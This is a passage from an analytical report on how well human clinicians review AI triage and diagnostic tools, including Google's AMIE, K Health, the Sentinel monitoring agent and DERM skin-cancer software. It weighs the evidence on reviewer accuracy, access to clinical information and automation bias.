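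Still, the study gives little reason to think that routine editing improves g-AMIE's work. The stronger argument for the review is that a physician might stop a rare, dangerous mistake, but 60 simulated cases are too few to show how often this would happen.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than physicians took for a full text consultation in an earlier Google study. If each of the four follow-ups took as long as a full consultation, the time saved would fall to about 33%. Typing is also probably slower than talking, so the time saved over an ordinary appointment could be smaller.

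Seven of the reviewers, interviewed by Google afterwards, found the editing mentally demanding, partly because the same note had to serve patients, other clinicians and billing staff. They also wanted options beyond approval or a follow-up, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

### A physician watches the conversation live

Google's first study of AMIE with real patients used a different safeguard. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) reported on 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. At the end of the chat, AMIE told the patient about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, before that clinician had reviewed anything.

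The safeguard was a second physician who watched the whole conversation over a video call with screen sharing. Seven physicians shared this job, and none treated a patient they had watched. They had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- someone was in immediate danger of harm
- the AI was causing the patient serious distress
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

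The supervising physicians never stopped a chat, but they spoke up three times: once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. After each chat, the supervising physician talked to the patient and could clear up any mistakes.

No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. The study also left out many riskier cases. Clinic staff had already judged that the patients didn't need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people seeking mental health care. Nobody in the study turned out to need emergency care, so the researchers couldn't tell whether AMIE would recognise someone who did.

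The treating clinician received an automatic summary and the transcript, which included the possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but the researchers kept it for their own comparison. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to look at the material before the appointment. The researchers had to email it because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system. When a resident (a doctor in training) saw the patient, only the resident received the material, not the supervising doctor. The clinician's review was therefore much less reliable than the one in g-AMIE, where no advice could go out until a physician had acted.

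In the other 44 surveys, clinicians had read the material. They found it helpful in 75% of these surveys and said in 57% that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

That influence makes AMIE's accuracy harder to judge. Its list included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, according to a review of patients' records eight weeks later. But 52 of the 98 final diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and some of those clinicians had read AMIE's list first. AMIE did somewhat better on these cases than on the 46 with a confirming test. Clinicians may have been following its suggestions, or the untested conditions may have been easier to recognise.

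Live supervision occupies a physician for at least as long as the conversation lasts, and the patient still needs an appointment. Live supervision makes sense for a first trial, but it can't relieve a shortage of doctors.

### Advice that physicians may never have seen

K Health, a US company, has a system in routine use that prepares a case for a physician. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues studied 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025).

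Patients answer an average of 25 questions in five minutes. The AI combines the answers with their medical records, ranks the possible diagnoses, and gives the physician suggestions for prescriptions, tests and referrals. It also gives patients initial information about conditions that match their symptoms. Every patient can then have a video visit with a physician, who makes the final decisions. If the AI puts the chance that a patient needs an emergency department in a middle range, it suggests that the physician consider that possibility and withholds its other advice.

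The AI and the physician agreed on everything in 262 visits (57%). Physician judges rated all the visits with disagreements and a sample of the rest. After the results were weighted for the sampling, the judges' ratings were optimal for the AI's recommendations in 77.1% of visits and for the physician's in 67.1%. The AI's recommendations were rated better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%, with no difference in the rest.

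In the study described in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice. The researchers had no record of who did, so nobody knows whether the physicians had read it. A senior member of the research team calls this the study's "major uncertainty."

The results' implications for human review depend on whether the physicians read the advice, and that information is missing. If they read it and rejected it, their overturns made care worse more often than better. If they never scrolled down to it, they didn't overturn anything, and the study compares two separate opinions. It would then show only that advice at the bottom of a screen does little good.

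The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because they could see the list before choosing, the figure measures agreement with the AI rather than accuracy.

The quality ratings in the K Health study also warrant some caution. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, notes that the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI, that K Health's employees took part in the judging, and that eight of them are among the paper's authors. The first two judges were at least two grades apart in 114 of the 199 disagreements, even though most of the complaints were simple, such as coughs and urinary infections. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI had withheld its advice, and a physician's judgement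 may matter most in those cases.

### Two physicians side with a monitoring agent

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, March 2026) did show reviewers the AI's reasoning. It tested Sentinel, an AI agent that triages blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients' homes. For each reading, Sentinel searches the patient's records and chooses one of four grades: emergency, urgent, monitor or not an issue.

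Six clinicians graded 500 past readings, with three clinicians per reading. A majority agreed on a grade for 467 of them. Sentinel's grade was more serious than the majority's in 105 cases and less serious in 38. Two physicians then re-graded the 17 cases in which Sentinel's grade was at least two levels more serious.

| The physician's new grade | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
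| At least as serious as Sentinel's | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Between Sentinel's and the majority's | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Same as the majority's | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 was a true over-escalation. That is a little generous to Sentinel, because in six cases the physicians still chose a less serious grade than Sentinel did.

Some of the escalations were clearly reasonable. An 87-year-old woman with swollen legs had gained about 5 kg in two days and had left hospital only the day before. Most of the original clinicians had graded her weight reading "not an issue". Sentinel classified it as urgent, one of the re-grading physicians agreed, and the other graded it an emergency. The original clinicians typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on a reading, so they could easily have missed a pattern like this.

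But the re-grading wasn't a neutral test. The physicians could see Sentinel's argument for each escalation, which may have swayed them through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it. In nine of the 17 cases, the original majority had also chosen the lowest grade, so any change had to be towards Sentinel's grade. A more informative test would have hidden Sentinel's reasoning and mixed these cases with others in which its grade had matched the majority's.

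Kim and colleagues report no similar re-grading of the 38 cases that Sentinel rated as less serious than the majority did. In 12 of these, the clinicians wanted someone to act within a day, but Sentinel's rating did not call for it. These are the more dangerous errors, and a physician who checked only Sentinel's alerts would never see them.

### The questions the AI did not ask

The physicians re-grading Sentinel's cases could at least search the patient's records for something it had missed. A physician reviewing a chatbot's interview often can't, because the missing fact may not be recorded anywhere.

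An omission is easiest to catch when the patient mentioned the missing detail. In one case, g-AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A reviewer can find such omissions by comparing the note with the transcript, but reading the whole transcript uses up some of the time the summary saves.

If the AI left out a question, the transcript won't help unless the reviewer thinks of that question independently. Results from Google's simulated study suggest that this is a real problem. Each of the 60 scenarios came with ten warning symptoms that examiners considered important to cover. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, missing about 215 of the 600. The four cases that reviewers sent for follow-up can account for at most 40 of those, so reviewers approved the other 56 cases with an average of at least three warning symptoms not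 covered.

Reviewers also didn't respond much to differences in coverage. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants covered fewer warning symptoms than g-AMIE, but reviewers approved their messages just as often. But reviewers asked for follow-up three times as often after interviews by the early-career physicians, who covered the fewest, so reviewers may notice when a lot is missing. This evidence is weak because the groups also differed in other ways.

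Most of the gaps probably did no harm in these scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues note that even a very good clinician wouldn't ask about every warning symptom. Evaluators, who knew the right answer, thought there was too little information in only 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases (the paper's appendix says one case). But simulated patients may make skipped questions look safer than they are. An actor with a known condition will usually answer "no" to a question about a different dangerous disease, so skipping it does no harm in the simulation. The question matters with real patients because a few would say "yes".

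If the transcript has nothing about a standard topic such as allergies or past surgery, g-AMIE writes "N/A" under that heading, so the reviewer can see the gap. But the note has no heading for the particular question that would distinguish a harmless headache from a dangerous one.

Sometimes the AI asks the right question and the patient gives an incomplete answer. Zeltzer and colleagues looked at 111 disagreements in which the AI or the physician had made a serious mistake, and examined why the judges preferred one set of recommendations. In about seven, the physician did better because the patient's story had changed or was inconsistent, for example when a patient first mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection during the video visit. In about five others, the AI's diagnosis was wrong, in some cases because it didn't match what the physician could see on video, such as a burst blood vessel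 in the eye. A physician who read only the chat would probably have missed most of these. The judges also found cases in which physicians overlooked warning signs that the AI caught, so talking to the patient doesn't guarantee a complete history either.

One of the three remarks from supervising physicians in the Boston clinic was a question about symptoms that might have meant an emergency. The patient turned out not to have the suspected condition, but a physician reading the transcript the next day would have had to contact the patient to find out.

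Physicians who later read the Boston transcripts rated the past medical history inadequate in two of 98 cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. Those patients used a newer version of AMIE, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 64.2%. The physicians were also judging broad topics, and an interview can cover every topic but still leave out an important question. A reviewer might do better with a list of the warning symptoms for the patient's complaint, showing which ones the AI had asked about. The list would have to come from somewhere other than the chatbot, or it could have the same gaps as the interview.

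Researchers could test whether such a list works by removing an important question and its answer from some transcripts and rewriting the notes to match. They could then compare how often reviewers with and without the list ask to speak to the patient.

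## Which images and clinical details the reviewer has

A physician who reads a chatbot's interview may lack a fact because nobody asked for it. In the skin cancer pathway, an imaging clinic collects a standard set of material, but the software and the two dermatologists who may follow it don't all get the same parts. Thomas and colleagues describe the arrangement in Birmingham and West Suffolk:

| | DERM | Second reader | Hospital dermatologist |
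| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dermoscopic image from the smartphone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close-up and location photographs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medical history | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra dermoscopic images from a dedicated camera | No | No | Yes, if staff took them |
| DERM's result | – | Yes (always "benign") | Yes |
| The patient in person | No | No | Not at this stage |

The manufacturer, Skin Analytics, states in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that DERM assesses only the dermoscopic images, and NICE's *The technologies* describes the algorithm in the same way. Accounts of the pathway can give the impression that DERM also uses the medical history. A diagram in the NICE committee papers, for example, shows staff collecting clinical information and images in one step, with the AI as the next. Clinic staff instead need the history to exclude lesions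 that DERM isn't licensed to assess, such as those with a previous biopsy.

The second reader therefore has the usual material for a remote skin assessment in the NHS. The committee papers containing the report by Walton and colleagues list this material as clinical information, a close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image. The dedicated camera is optional, and dermatologists at some hospitals ask for it.

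### What an overturned discharge can tell us

The second reader might overturn a discharge because of something in the history or the close-up, because they interpreted the dermoscopic image differently from DERM, or because they agreed that the lesion was probably harmless but wanted to be safer. Thomas and colleagues counted the overturns but didn't publish the reasons, so nobody can tell from their data how much the extra information contributed.

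The hospital dermatologists' decision to discharge 36% of these patients is also hard to interpret. Some of the dermatologists had a sharper or better-lit image from the dedicated camera, which may have settled a doubt that was reasonable with only the smartphone image. Others had the same information as the second reader and disagreed. Thomas and colleagues don't report how many patients had the extra images, so the 36% can't be used as the second readers' error rate.

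Among version A's discharges, 12 patients were found to have cancer. The second readers became suspicious about all 12 without seeing the dedicated camera's images. The smartphone images and medical history were enough to get these patients to the hospital, though the dedicated camera's images may have helped the hospital afterwards.

Version A of the software missed two melanoma deposits beneath the skin, which no software could reliably recognise from a photograph of the unchanged surface. A note that the patient had already had a melanoma, or could feel a lump, might have alerted a dermatologist, though Thomas and colleagues don't report what clues there were.

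They do recommend investigating, after every missed cancer, whether the history, the close-up or the dermoscopic image was the key to the diagnosis. There are enough cases to make this worthwhile. Company figures in the NICE papers cover 12,856 lesions that DERM had marked for discharge and that had a final diagnosis by November 2023. These lesions included 100 cancers, 33 of which were melanomas. A panel could look first at only the dermoscopic images from those 100 cases, and then at the rest of the case information, to estimate how many of the errors a better reading of the image could have prevented.

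### The same picture or a different one

A reviewer who has only the software's input can catch a cancer that the software missed only if the image shows a sign of it. A reviewer who also has other information may catch the cancer even if the image shows no sign.

The difference becomes more important as software improves. Take the earlier example of 18 missed cancers among 10,000 referrals, and suppose that 12 show a warning sign in the dermoscopic image and six look entirely harmless in it. Suppose also that the reviewer notices two-thirds of the visible signs, and that the close-up or history gives away half of the six others. A better version of the software then learns to recognise nine of the 12 visible signs:

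| | Current software | Better software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed cancers with a sign in the image | 12 | 3 |
| Missed cancers without one | 6 | 6 |
| Caught by a reviewer with only that image | 8 | 2 |
| Caught by a reviewer with the close-up and history too | 11 | 5 |

The better software cuts the first reviewer's contribution by three-quarters and the second's by about half. In practice, the first reviewer would probably contribute even less, because the signs the software still misses are likely to be the subtle ones.

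More information doesn't guarantee a large advantage, however. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports a study in which DERM found 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working remotely found 97.0%. Specificity was 73.3% for DERM and 71.9% for the dermatologists. The percentages of cancers found would fit 63 and 65 out of 67, a difference of two. The dermatologists differed from DERM both in the information they had and in how they read images, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the information. Measuring that value requires giving the same or similar clinicians different amounts of information.

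### Giving dermatologists more to look at

In *Man against machine reloaded*, Haenssle, Fink and colleagues asked 96 dermatologists to assess 100 skin lesions, 40 of them cancerous or precancerous. For each lesion, the dermatologists first saw only a dermoscopic image and chose between treatment, follow-up and no action. They then saw a close-up, the patient's age and sex, and the lesion's site, and chose again. The researchers also ran Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial program, on the dermoscopic images.

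| | Sensitivity, dermoscopic image only | Sensitivity, all information | Specificity, dermoscopic image only | Specificity, all information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All dermatologists | 89.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Under 2 years' experience | 85.7% | 92.9% | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| 2–5 years | 89.7% | 94.7% | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| Over 5 years | 91.1% | 94.8% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Moleanalyzer Pro | 95.0% | – | 76.7% | – |

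With the extra information, the average dermatologist missed 2.4 of the 40 serious lesions instead of 4.4, with almost no change in false alarms. Sensitivity rose most among the least experienced. When the dermatologists only had to say whether a lesion was benign, sensitivity rose from 83.8% to 90.6% and specificity from 77.6% to 82.4%.

When Haenssle and colleagues adjusted Moleanalyzer Pro to match the dermatologists' average specificity, its sensitivity was still 95.0%. The software was therefore better than the average dermatologist at reading the dermoscopic image, and the dermatologists roughly caught up only when they had more to look at. A reviewer who saw only that image would, on average, read it less accurately than the software. The reviewer could still catch some of its mistakes, but would have less reason to overrule it.

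The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to what a second reader would catch. Every dermatologist saw the dermoscopic image first and the full set immediately afterwards, so some of the gain may come from thinking about each lesion twice. The results are also averages over all 100 lesions, whereas a second reader sees only those the software has cleared. Moleanalyzer Pro missed two of the 40 serious lesions, both squamous cell carcinomas, and the averages don't show whether the extra information helped anyone recognise them.

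A randomised trial by Ferrándiz, Ojeda-Vila and colleagues (2017), *Internet-based skin cancer screening using clinical images alone or in conjunction with dermoscopic images*, assigned 454 patients in Spain to a remote consultation using ordinary photographs, either alone or with dermoscopic images. Each group had different patients, so no reviewer saw the same case twice.

Müller, Wolber and colleagues used an online quiz to test the effect of adding a dermoscopic image to a close-up, and vice versa, in *Comparative and complementary diagnostic value of dermatoscopy and clinical close-up photography*. The 283 participants included dermatologists, doctors training in dermatology and GPs. Each of the 1,567 lesions had both types of image. Participants made a diagnosis from one image, chosen at random, and could change it after seeing the other.

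| Study | Images available | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferrándiz and colleagues | Ordinary photographs | 86.6% | 72.3% |
| Ferrándiz and colleagues | Ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| Müller and colleagues | Close-up only | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Müller and colleagues | Dermoscopic image only | 85.0% | 66.8% |

In the Spanish trial, dermoscopic images cut false alarms from about 28 to about four per 100 people without cancer. In the quiz, people working from a dermoscopic image alone raised more false alarms than those working from a close-up alone. The quiz participants were less specialised, and most of the harmless lesions came from patients whose doctors had been worried enough to order a biopsy. Such lesions are harder to recognise as harmless than those in an ordinary clinic.

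Both studies support giving the reviewer the dermoscopic image. But DERM already has that image, so the more relevant result for the second read is the effect of adding a close-up. In the quiz, adding a close-up to the dermoscopic image raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, while adding a dermoscopic image to a close-up raised it by 5.7. The benefit of the close-up also depended heavily on the type of lesion. The next table shows how many wrong answers participants corrected after seeing the second image for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. A figure below 1 means the second image did more harm than good.

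| Lesion | Close-up added to dermoscopic image | Dermoscopic image added to close-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | 1.17 | 3.54 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1.21 | 2.35 |
| Ordinary mole | 2.29 | 0.63 |
| Blood vessel growth | 0.35 | 5.00 |

The close-up clearly helped participants recognise ordinary moles, but its effect on recognising the two cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Its overall benefit among the most skilled third of participants, who are the closest match for a consultant second reader, could also have been due to chance.

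This doesn't fully agree with Haenssle and colleagues' results, in which even experienced dermatologists found more cancers when they had more information. One possible reason is that those dermatologists also learned the patient's age, sex and lesion site. A new dark spot means something different on a 75-year-old's face than on a 20-year-old's back. Neither study separated the effect of these details from that of the close-up, but if the details produced much of the gain, a second reader may benefit more from the history than from the close-up.

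### Clinical history and AI predictions in radiology

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed experiments in which people read the same tests with and without clinical details about the patient. Readers were generally more accurate with the details, mainly because they found more disease without a matching drop in specificity. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*. The tests and diseases in these studies varied too much for one pair of sensitivity and specificity figures to mean much.

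None of that shows how clinical history compares with help from AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested the two together in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays under four conditions:

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| Clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, AI and history |

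The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's reason for the X-ray. The AI had only the X-ray. Radiologists estimated the probability that each possible finding was present, and the researchers compared these estimates with the judgement of a panel of expert radiologists. They based their main measure of accuracy on these probabilities, which capture more than a single sensitivity and specificity would.

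Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. AI predictions made no difference on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes in how radiologists used the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also treated the predictions as separate evidence, when both the predictions and their opinions were based on the same X-rays.

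The overlap matters because a reviewer can count the same evidence twice. As a simplified example, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and the X-ray has a shadow that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The shadow raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the case because of the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength multiplies the odds by four again, reaching 16:9, or 64%. The correct probability is still about 31%, because the flag adds no new evidence.

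If the second piece of evidence is instead a high fever, which is also four times as common with pneumonia as without it, the radiologist can reasonably multiply by four again, assuming the fever and the shadow aren't closely linked. Clinical history is therefore easier to use well than a second opinion on the same image, which adds only what the radiologist hadn't already seen.

The same reasoning applies when the reviewer checks the software rather than getting help from it. A second dermatologist's doubts about the same dermoscopic image partly repeat the software's analysis, but doubts based on the patient's history don't. The experiment used chest X-rays from past patients, though, and the radiologists' answers didn't affect anyone's treatment, so the benefit could be larger or smaller in a live triage service.

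### A test for information the software lacks

A reviewer may have access to the patient's history but never use it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test of whether clinicians' decisions contain useful information beyond the software's input. The test requires a record of the input, the clinician's decision and the outcome for each patient.

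The test starts from the assumption that the clinician has nothing useful to add. In the usual notation, with X for the software's input, Ŷ for the clinician's decision and Y for the outcome, this assumption is:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

In words, once we know the software's input, the clinician's decision gives no further clue about the outcome. The researchers then check whether the records contradict this:

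1. They pair patients whose inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Within each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the clinician's two decisions.
3. They measure how well the resulting decisions fit the outcomes, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
4. They count how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones did.

If the clinician has no extra information, swapping decisions between two patients who look the same to the software shouldn't affect how well the decisions match the patients' outcomes. If the real decisions match better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the clinician must have known something that distinguished the patients.

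With yes-or-no decisions, a pair of patients is informative only if the clinician treated them differently and their outcomes also differed. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and in 65 of them the clinician admitted the patient who became seriously ill and sent home the one who didn't. Guessing would get about 50 right. The chance of guessing 65 or more correctly is about 1 in 570, so the clinician very probably had useful information.

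Alur and colleagues applied the test to patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score uses a few facts, including blood pressure and haemoglobin, to indicate which of these patients can safely go home. The physicians' decisions passed the test, so the physicians seemed to be using information the score left out. Yet the score was arguably more accurate overall than the physicians.

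A physician may have information the software lacks but combine it badly with the rest. A hospital therefore can't decide whether to keep the physician just by comparing the physician's accuracy with the software's, as many studies do. A physician who is less accurate overall may still know which of the software's discharges are dangerous. The best arrangement might be to let the software use the information it has and ask the physician only about what the software lacks.

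A reviewer can also fail the test and still be useful, because the test measures whether the clinician could improve on the best possible use of the software's input, and real software falls short of that. In the example of the 18 missed cancers, the reviewer who had only the dermoscopic image caught eight but would fail. A hospital could detect this kind of help by pairing patients with the same software score instead of the same input. A reviewer who passes this easier test adds something to the current software, perhaps just by reading the image better.

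For skin cancer, the pairing is difficult because no two dermoscopic images are the same. If the paired images were only roughly alike, a reviewer could pass by noticing small differences that the software could also detect. A bigger obstacle is that discharged patients weren't biopsied, so Thomas and colleagues' data can't support the test. A set of lesions with known diagnoses, like the one Haenssle and colleagues used, would be a more practical place to start.

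### Cancers on skin that nobody photographed

A reviewer with every photograph and a full history still can't assess skin outside the pictures. *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals* (Eid, Elaribi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what an image review can miss. The study, which didn't involve AI, compared patients a dermatologist in Newport, Wales, assessed in person with patients the same dermatologist assessed from dermoscopic and other images between July and December 2025.

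| | In person | From images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 201 | 378 |
| Median age | 77 | 63 |
| Referred lesions | 207 | 415 |
| Cancers among them, including in situ | 60 (29.0%) | 63 (15.2%) |
| Other cancers found on the skin | 24 | Not looked for |

The 24 other cancers were 19 basal cell carcinomas, four squamous cell carcinomas and one melanoma in situ. A perfect reading of photographs of the referred lesions would have found 60 of the 84 cancers in the in-person group, or 71%.

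That share would almost certainly be lower among the patients assessed from images, because consultants had deliberately sent older and higher-risk patients to the in-person clinic, including some who needed a full skin check. Eid and colleagues also had no long-term results for the people discharged from either clinic, so they couldn't count the cancers that remote assessment missed.

The harm also depends on whether the referred lesion looks like cancer. If it does, the patient will probably see a dermatologist anyway, who may then notice the other lesion. The patients at risk are those whose referred lesion is harmless and who are quickly discharged with a cancer elsewhere. The published results don't separate these two groups.

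These cancers affect the choice between remote and in-person assessment, but have little bearing on whether to keep the second read. DERM, the second reader and a hospital dermatologist working remotely would all miss a cancer on the patient's back if the clinic had photographed only the face. DERM's published sensitivity covers only lesions that DERM assessed, so it doesn't include such a cancer as a miss.

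Examining everyone in person would solve this problem but bring back the shortage of appointments that led hospitals to use remote assessment. Clinical experts told NICE that full skin checks can find additional lesions but aren't currently practical because of limited capacity. Eid and colleagues suggest offering these checks to people at higher risk, such as those with previous skin cancer, many atypical moles or a weakened immune system, whatever the referred lesion looks like. Some services already send people with a history of skin cancer straight to an in-person appointment. Because this happens before the software makes any decision, it could protect them even in a service with no second reader.

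### When more information leads to wrong reversals

Extra information can also lead a reviewer to overturn a correct decision. In Müller and colleagues' quiz, when participants saw a dermoscopic image in addition to a close-up of an ordinary mole, they corrected 63 mistakes for every 100 new ones they made. The magnified view shows small irregularities that can resemble melanoma. Less experienced participants were probably more likely to overinterpret them, but even the most skilled group classified moles more accurately from the close-up alone.

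This result is less worrying for the second read because DERM has already judged the dermoscopic image. The second reader's extra image is the close-up, which helped participants recognise moles. If close-ups were the main influence, second readers should mostly have confirmed DERM's discharges. They overturned about four in ten, so caution or the medical history more likely explains those reversals.

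Even an accurate patient history can lead a reviewer to overturn many correct discharges. Suppose that 60% of patients with a missed cancer report that the lesion has changed recently, compared with 20% of patients whose lesions are harmless. A reported change then triples the odds of cancer. But among the 6,598 discharges in the earlier example, a reviewer who sent back everyone reporting a change would catch about 11 of the 18 cancers and overturn about 1,320 correct discharges. Fewer than 1% of the patients sent back would have cancer.

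The real figures could be worse, because GPs have already used recent change as a reason to refer. It is one of the referral criteria in the papers accompanying Walton and colleagues' report, and many people with harmless lesions are in the pathway because of it. If half of the people with harmless lesions report a change, the reviewer would overturn about 3,290 correct discharges to find the same 11 cancers. Details that the GP didn't act on, or didn't know about, would be more useful to a second reader than a repeat of the reason for referral.

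Breast screening has the opposite problem, because prior mammograms may have led the panels in Warren and colleagues' study to dismiss some cancers. Any additional detail that raises or lowers suspicion will be misleading for some patients.

The experiments still support giving reviewers more information. Haenssle and colleagues found a clear gain in sensitivity with almost no loss of specificity, and the radiology reviews also support this. However, the details they gave dermatologists were neutral facts, such as age and lesion site. A patient's worrying account of a changing mole might have produced more false alarms. Their test set also had 40 serious lesions in 100, so a dermatologist who acted on a weak suspicion was often right. The same suspicion would nearly always be wrong for lesions that software has already cleared.

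A hospital could test which details help the second reader by showing them in stages. The reader would record a decision after seeing the dermoscopic image, then after the close-up, and then after the history. The hospital could then link each changed decision to the detail that prompted it, and compare the cancers and false alarms that resulted. A single trust would find too few cancers to learn much. But if reviewers found one cancer per 130 discharges, as they did with version A, 10,000 staged reviews across several trusts would include about 77 cancers.

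## How seeing the machine's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer usually sees the software's answer along with the images and the patient's history. The answer can save the reviewer from a mistake when it is correct, but the reviewer can also accept a wrong answer because the software gave it, which is called automation bias. Automation bias is a particular problem in triage because services employ reviewers to catch the software's wrong answers.

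### When the advice is wrong

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to judge its output critically. Half received the advice unchanged, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the unchanged advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, so the gap on the three with errors was presumably about twice as large.

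The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap is hard to interpret. Some physicians who received flawed advice would have got a case wrong on their own, and they only missed the help that correct advice would have given. Automation bias refers only to cases where the advice led a physician away from a correct diagnosis.

A trial in lung pathology helps separate automation bias from mistakes that pathologists also make unaided, because they diagnosed the same samples with and without AI. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the software, and in only 12 had they changed from right to wrong. The software may have done some harm in the 81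 by confirming a mistaken opinion, but mostly it failed on samples that pathologists also found difficult.

Experiments with deliberately wrong AI results show much larger effects. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, once without AI and three times with results the researchers had made up. Four X-rays showed lung cancer but came with a "normal" result. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when they had no AI result and 21–33% when they had the wrong one. Only five radiologists took part, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

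The best-known experiment of this kind is by Dratsch and colleagues, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
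| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Again, part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. Any rating outside the correct category also counted as wrong, though some of these mistakes would not change the decision on whether to recall a woman. Even so, very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong.

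Experience also helped in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased the influence of the software's answer on people reading pathology samples.

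### Before, alongside or after

A service can show the software's answer before the reviewer looks at the case, alongside the images, or only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. MASAI's radiologists saw the score first, while PRAIM's alerts and GEMINI's extra review came after radiologists had cleared the scan. In the skin cancer second read, the dermatologist knows that DERM has labelled every case in the queue benign, which is an extreme case of showing the answer first.

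Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two of these orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own. Others answered first, with access to ordinary reference sources, and could revise their answers after seeing its analysis.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
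| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians with ordinary sources only | 75% | – |
| AI's answer first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI's answer after the physician's | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The difference in overall score between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. That makes sense, because the AI was usually right. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's answers, so the trial shows how order affects the benefit of good advice but doesn't show how it affects the chance of catching bad advice.

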